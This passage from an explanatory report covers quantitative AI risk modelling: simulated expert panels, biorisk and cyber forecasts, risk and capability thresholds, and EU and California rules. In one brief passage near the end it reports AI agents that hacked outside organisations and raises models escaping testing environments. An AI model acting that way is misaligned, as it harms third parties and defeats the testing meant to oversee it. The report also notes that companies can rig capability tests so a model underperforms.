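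For all nine scenarios, SaferAI also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and told it to answer as five different security specialists. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, make the general case for this approach. Language models have read much of the technical literature that experts rely on, and they are cheap enough to use for risks that would never justify a panel of people. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.)

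In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they cause, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of attackers, attempts and damage, the total would be one eighth as large. The human estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

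Nobody knows whether the human experts or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts disagreed less, but they sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense if that AI could also solve all the easier ones.

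Close agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence that they are right. One language model played all five, so their estimates draw on the same training data and are likely to share its mistakes. A second round of estimates didn't improve their answers, though it usually helps people in a Delphi study. It is also somewhat circular to rely on a language model to judge how dangerous language models are.

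Eight of the nine models have no human estimates of uplift for comparison, though one expert checked them for implausible values. If the pattern in the ransomware scenario holds for them too, their totals are lower than a human panel's would have been. The pattern could also affect the comparisons that SaferAI recommends. The simulated experts' estimates were low for quantities but not for probabilities, so they may attribute more of the added harm to a higher chance of success than human estimates would.

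### Checking the models against real attacks

Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, are closer to real conditions than most benchmarks. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) welcome the use of these ranges by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

But SaferAI's models are meant to predict how much harm follows if attackers have an AI of a given ability, so even an AI that broke into every such network couldn't confirm or refute their estimates. The result might show that the late-2025 scores were out of date and that the estimates for much stronger AI were now the relevant ones. It wouldn't show how many criminals would use such a system, how well real defenders would respond or how much damage would follow.

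Reports of real attacks come closer to measuring what the models predict. An overall rise in AI-assisted attacks would be consistent with the direction of SaferAI's results, but it couldn't show whether the model had the right factors, because the rise could come from new attackers or from existing ones attacking more often. Jackson and colleagues warn that incident records often lack detail about the tools attackers used, and that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI contributed.

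Only an extraordinary year would contradict the models' estimates of total harm. For small-company ransomware, the simulated range includes average damage of both $20 million and $1 billion a year. Murray and colleagues explain that even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI systems and criminal tactics are changing at the same time. They suggest testing narrower predictions instead. One of their models predicts that each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it didn't appear, that would be evidence against the model.

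GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* proposes other signs to look for, including AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud operations. These signs could show whether criminals have adopted AI, but not how much extra harm this causes.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

There are far fewer past cases of deliberate epidemics to provide a baseline, and researchers have mostly asked forecasters about the final outcome directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths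 in 2028.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models had reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Multiplying by 100,000 deaths gives 300 expected deaths a year at the baseline and 1,500 with the more capable AI. These are minimums because the epidemic could kill many more people. If one in ten such epidemics killed ten million people and the rest killed 100,000, the expected deaths would be about 3,300 and 16,400 a year.

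The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may overstate how much that ability alone would add to the risk. Forecasters who are told that AI has matched the virologists also learn that AI has improved quickly in general, and they may raise their estimates for that reason too. The forecasts will also be very hard to check, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at an annual risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%.

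The panel also estimated how the risk would change if governments or companies took various precautions, a question that surveys about extinction seldom include. For example, a safeguard that halved the increase would prevent at least 600 expected deaths a year, which a government could weigh against the safeguard's cost.

Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, starts from a hypothetical experiment in which access to AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can carry out a demanding piece of laboratory work. Murray and colleagues describe how Righetti estimated the resulting increase in the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Multiplying that increase by the number of people the epidemic would kill gives the additional expected deaths. For example, if the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people rose by half a percentage point,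 expected deaths would rise by 5,000 a year. Testers can measure how much AI helps the undergraduates, but the rest of the calculation still depends on judgments about how many people would attempt an attack and how far an outbreak would spread.

Righetti and John Halstead did something similar for computer worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, they asked experts what would happen if a particular AI ability became widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which rules for releasing such an AI would reduce the risk most.

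### Asking for the total or for the parts

The epidemic panel estimated the final outcome directly, while SaferAI's experts estimated the inputs to an equation. One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that asking security experts directly about total damage would be more accurate. An expert estimating the total can allow for things the equation leaves out, such as companies improving their defences as losses grow, or governments intervening.

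SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that older research supports splitting estimates into parts. It admitted that combining the parts might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. It also values knowing where the risk comes from, which a single total can't show. Laboratory evidence on splitting questions is similarly mixed.

SaferAI had also found it easier to reach a consensus on narrow questions. The commenter considered this a bad reason to prefer them, since experts who agree on every part but not on the total must disagree with the equation that combines them, and the analyst's choice of equation then hides the real uncertainty. SaferAI thought that experts who give different totals may instead be imagining different attacks. Asking the same experts for both the parts and the total would help settle this, and SaferAI hopes to do so when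 it has the time and money.

### Bands and Bayesian networks

Other researchers doubt that precise probabilities are worth having at this stage. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues summarise, sort risks into broad bands. One scale runs from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and another divides likelihood into bands that span orders of magnitude. They suggest estimating the likelihood of a scenario as

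P(AI has the ability) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone does)

Suppose the first probability is between 10% and 100%, and the other two are each between 1% and 10%. Their product could be from 0.001% to 1%, a thousandfold range. If the three probabilities are independent and each is spread evenly across its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the products lie between about 0.005% and 0.2%. That range is too wide for choosing between two similar safeguards, but it may be narrow enough to show that one danger deserves attention before another. Assessors can also cover many more dangers this way, because each takes less work.

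A Bayesian network represents more of the connections between causes. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities whose arrows point to it. SaferAI uses a simple one to combine its factors. Jackson and colleagues compare it with a network that some of them helped to design, which estimates whether AI-enabled cyberattacks have passed a limit on acceptable risk. That network includes the defenders, whose behaviour SaferAI's models hold constant.

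The estimated chance of an attack depends partly on how defenders respond to the threat, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers have strong AI, and the yearly chance of a major attack is 8% if defenders adopt AI slowly and 2% if they adopt it quickly. Suppose also that defenders would have a 40% chance of adopting quickly if attackers lacked strong AI. If that chance stays at 40% when attackers do have it, the yearly chance of a major attack is 5.6%. But if the threat raises the chance of quick adoption to, say, 70%, the yearly chance of a major attack is 3.8%.

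A network requires many more estimates than a simple product of probabilities. A yes-or-no event that depends on three other yes-or-no events needs 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. When there is little data, a detailed network may look more precise than a simple product without being so.

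### Unlisted scenarios, fast changes and missing data

Jackson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop of 22 experts. Several people from SaferAI co-wrote the paper, as did Wisakanto and Lohn, which means much of the criticism comes from people who build such models.

Their first concern is that the nine scenarios may cover only part of the danger, in which case the sum of the estimates is a minimum for the total. SaferAI's models also assume that attackers can succeed only by the routes the analysts listed. Bayesian networks usually allow for unlisted routes with a small extra probability, called a leak, which serves the same purpose as the "other" scenario in a reactor study. SaferAI set it to zero to keep the models simple. In the worked example, a 2% chance of success by an unlisted route would raise the expected damage from $180 million to about $221 million.

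Murray and colleagues reply that wholly new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Assuming the same for the next five years would be much riskier.

Other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that attackers can get around all of an AI's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. If safeguards kept the benefits of AI from half of the attackers in the worked example, the extra $130 million of damage would fall to about $65 million. The estimate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum, and you would have to know the size of each bias to tell whether it is too high or too low.

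The second concern is that too few people work on risk models to keep up with new AI systems and new tactics, as workshop participants worried. SaferAI's use of benchmarks partly addresses this, because analysts can enter a new system's score without asking the experts again. That stops working once AI can solve the hardest task, since the scores can't rise any further. The participants mostly wanted modellers to update their work when something important changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only at fixed dates.

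The hardest problem, as with forecasts of extinction, is the lack of data for checking the models. SaferAI had not compared its cyber models with incident data when it wrote its post, though it planned to.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models and comparing them. One model might estimate yearly damage at $50 million and another at $500 million, but the same defence might prevent the most harm in both, and that could be enough to choose it. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models, but they can give more weight to those that have predicted best. AI risk models have no such track record. Agreement between models is also less reassuring when they rely on the same experts, benchmarks or language model.

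Researchers can test some parts of a scenario model. In an uplift study, they measure how much better people with AI do on a task than people without it. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions for such studies before the results are known. A wrong prediction would mean that their estimates of attackers' skills need revising. The studies would not test their estimates of the number of attackers or the damage attackers do.

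## How AI developers and regulators use numerical risk limits

After estimating a risk, people still have to decide whether to accept it. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have set risk thresholds, which are limits stated as a probability or an expected amount of harm. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are limits stated in terms of what an AI system can do.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

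Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Nobody can test a plane for that long, so engineers have to calculate the rate of such failures from the failure rates of the plane's parts.

You also need to know whether a limit covers each danger separately or all of them together. If a plane could fail in 100 such ways, each exactly at the limit, one of them would happen about every 10 million flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American regulators changed what their limits for rocket launches cover. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They now allow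 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but a rocket with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others would fail the old test and pass the new one.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals compare the risk from a reactor with risks that people already face. Under the 1983 version, possible accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living within a mile, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people living within 50 miles. The Commission uses the goals to help decide whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

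British nuclear regulators use two limits for a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of being killed by it each year, and a filter would halve that risk. The filter would save an expected 0.005 lives a year, worth $50,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. An operator that maximised expected value would pay up to $50,000 a year for the filter, but under the British rule it might have to pay several times as much. Critics say the rule is vague and can make people too cautious and hold back innovation.

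### Limits that are stricter on large accidents

Many regulators also limit how often accidents of different sizes may happen, allowing fewer as the number of deaths rises. The table shows two invented sets of limits:

| Deaths in one accident | Proportional limit, per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit | Stricter limit, per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
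| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer under the proportional limit and a hundred times rarer under the stricter one. Suppose one factory has an accident that kills 10 people once every 100 years on average, and another has one that kills 1,000 people once every 10,000 years. Both cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, so both meet the proportional limit. The second factory fails the stricter limit and would have to make its accident a hundred times less likely.

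Regulators disagree widely about where to set such limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British body considered a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office set its limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The difference in activities probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

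Also, nobody could show that an advanced AI system met these limits if they were extended to human extinction. For eight billion deaths, the proportional limit in the table would be 1 in 80 billion a year, and the stricter one would be about 1 in 64 billion billion. Kent's standard for particle colliders, a yearly risk below 1 in 10¹⁵, has the same problem.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. One exception is shipping, where regulators used aviation to estimate how much benefit, measured by company revenue, should accompany each expected death. For example, if airlines earned $1 billion for each death, a shipping business that earned $200 million could be allowed 0.2 expected deaths a year.

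The same ratio would allow an AI company with $40 billion in annual revenue to cause 40 expected deaths a year, and the allowance would rise with its sales. Revenue is also a poor measure of AI's benefits, since it can leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how an AI capability could lead to harm and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold, and an AI system that reaches it needs more safeguards.

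In the epidemic forecasts described earlier, for example, more capable AI raised the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.5 percentage points. The AI abilities in those forecasts would add 1.2 points, putting them above the capability threshold. A company whose AI had these abilities would need safeguards that removed at least 58% of the increase. The company could then make most of its decisions by testing for the abilities, without estimating the chance of an epidemic each time.

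Companies could also compare a new risk estimate with the limit before each release, as companies in many other industries do. Koessler and colleagues think this can be a useful additional check, but that the estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody fully understands why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know how people use their systems, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

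They suggest that a company that crosses a risk threshold could face something less than a ban. It might have to run more tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. The company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too loose based on the risk estimates, if it had good reasons to distrust them.

A regulator that limits how much each AI system may increase risk has to choose a baseline from which to measure the increase. Suppose each system may add at most 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Ten companies could each release a system that adds 0.1 points, and all would comply, but together they would add a full point. If companies may also count their rivals' future systems as part of the baseline, each can justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless. Koessler and colleagues identify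 this danger but do not settle which baseline to use.

The period a limit covers also matters. A 12-month limit is convenient for a company that plans yearly, but it would miss an attack that took several years to prepare.

Researchers at SaferAI have since proposed a larger role for risk estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one option in which developers would model the risks of their systems and independent experts would audit the risk models. Regulators would then compare the results with preset limits when deciding whether to certify a system for release.

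Touzet and colleagues don't want to rely on probabilities alone. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. For instance, a reactor might have to survive the loss of any one pump, however rarely pumps fail. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI systems, because developers train them on data instead of designing each part to do a known job. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, their proposal depends heavily on the probability estimates that Koessler and colleagues distrust.

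### What developers' frameworks measure

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by estimates of risk, but also by AI capabilities or other factors. Three leading developers had by then published safety frameworks based on capabilities:

| Developer | Framework | How it treated risk in 2023–24, according to Koessler and colleagues |
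|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Matched safeguards to capabilities that would raise the risk past an "unacceptable threshold" |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Used the term "risk thresholds" for limits that it defined by capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Set capability thresholds with the help of risk models |

Koessler and colleagues found no clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that any of these companies would accept. The companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause great harm, and less often how likely that harm was, although Anthropic planned to consider likelihood in future. Google's general AI principles came closest to a risk threshold, with a promise to go ahead only where benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. This promise requires comparing expected benefit with expected harm, but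 it includes no numbers or method for doing so.

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues wrote that developers' frameworks still set thresholds for capabilities rather than risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also describes all three frameworks as using capability thresholds to trigger stronger controls.

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that companies can test for them. They can check whether an AI system completes a set of tasks, but nobody can observe a yearly risk of 0.1%. However, two systems with the same abilities can pose very different risks. Suppose one is available to 1,000 vetted scientists and the other to 100 million anonymous users. If one user in a million would misuse such a system, probably none of the scientists would, but about 100 of the anonymous users would. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly objects that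 current thresholds barely address who may obtain a capability.

Capability thresholds for different dangers can also be inconsistent. A company might stop at a level of hacking ability that would cause 10 expected deaths a year, but continue to a level of biological ability that would cause 1,000. It could notice this only by estimating both risks in the same unit, though even rough estimates could reveal a hundredfold difference.

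### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computing power is easy to measure in advance but is only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to find models that need closer study.

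Companies can comply by following a voluntary code. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how to assess four systemic risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are the main requirements that concern risk estimates:

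| Part of the Code | What the company has to do | Whether it has to give a number for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.3 | Use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" | No |
| Measure 3.4 | "Estimate the probability and severity of harm" | No |
| Measure 4.1 | Set measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, and allow a safety margin | No, but the tiers may include risk estimates |
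| Measure 4.2 | Go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable | No |
| Measures 7.2 and 7.3 | Send the EU's AI Office its estimates and a detailed justification | No |

The Code requires an estimate of probability, but Measure 3.4 allows estimates to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A company could give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or it could describe the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high".

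The phrase "state of the art" is even vaguer. The Code's glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but doesn't name any method of risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on a method either. A company might build a detailed scenario model like SaferAI's or sort risks into broad bands, and it is unclear whether a regulator could reject either choice.

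Some of the Code's other requirements would make an estimate easier to challenge. The company has to describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Its safety margin has to take account of how accurate similar past assessments have been, though hardly any such record exists for rare catastrophes. The company also has to estimate when it will reach the next tier of risk, and it can give this estimate as a probability distribution. Unlike most estimates of catastrophe, that forecast can be checked within a few years.

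The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission, which includes the office, can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it put the chance of that fine at one in ten, the expected cost would be €60 million, which might be less than the profit it would lose by delaying a release. Losing access to the European market could cost it much more.

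Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

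The office may struggle to check complicated risk models. In a statement reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's lead drafters called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

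California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets a number for the severity of harm but not for its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks. The law doesn't specify whether a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million is "material". Jackson and colleagues note that it also leaves the method of assessment largely undefined.

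### Whether numbers make companies easier to check

Words like "unlikely" can hide large disagreements. If a company calls the chance of an accident that would kill a million people "very low", one reader may think of one in a thousand and another of one in a million. The first means 1,000 expected deaths and the second means one. Both readers could approve the release without noticing that they disagree.

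Murray and colleagues argue that numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a company predicts that AI will increase the damage from a type of attack tenfold and the damage hardly changes, people can see that something was wrong with the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument is strongest for common harms such as fraud, because a few years without a catastrophe reveal little about the risk of a rare one.

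Koessler and colleagues expect that setting a risk threshold in advance will prevent a company from persuading itself afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they also expect the threshold to encourage the company to deceive itself about the size of the risk, because it has a stronger reason to produce an estimate below the limit.

A company may be able to do this without lying. In the earlier cyberattack example, the chance of more than $1 billion in yearly damage was 2% if errors were independent and 15% if they shared a cause. Under a 5% limit, a company could pass by assuming independence, as many analysts already do for convenience.

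The shuttle programme illustrates this danger, since NASA assumed a far lower booster failure rate than the record supported. But because its managers had put a number on the risk of losing a shuttle, Feynman could show that it was implausible, though he did so only after seven people had died. A claim that the risk was "very low" would have been harder to refute. Kent could likewise challenge the collider reviewers because they had published their bounds. In both cases, the number was useful only because an outsider examined it.

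Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and asking different assessors to estimate each one. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the overall estimate towards a particular result. But whoever combines the estimates can still choose an equation that gives the result they want. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators may need to make their own estimates.

Companies can also influence the results of capability tests, for example by giving the AI system too little time or poor tools so that it fails tasks it could have completed. The EU Code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to draw out at least as much capability from a model in testing as the relevant attackers could. Outside testers can also check a result by repeating the test within weeks, whereas nobody can repeat a year of history to check the estimated probability of an epidemic. This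 is a good reason to let capability tests trigger safeguards, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, even though a risk estimate is closer to what people care about.

Companies could still publish the estimates behind their capability thresholds. Suppose the limit on a yearly risk is 0.5%, and the company estimates the risk at 0.1% while a regulator estimates it at 1%. Both estimates may be unreliable, but if both sides show their calculations, they can find out whether they disagree about what the AI system can do, how many people would misuse it or how well the safeguards work. They could settle some of those disagreements by testing before the release.
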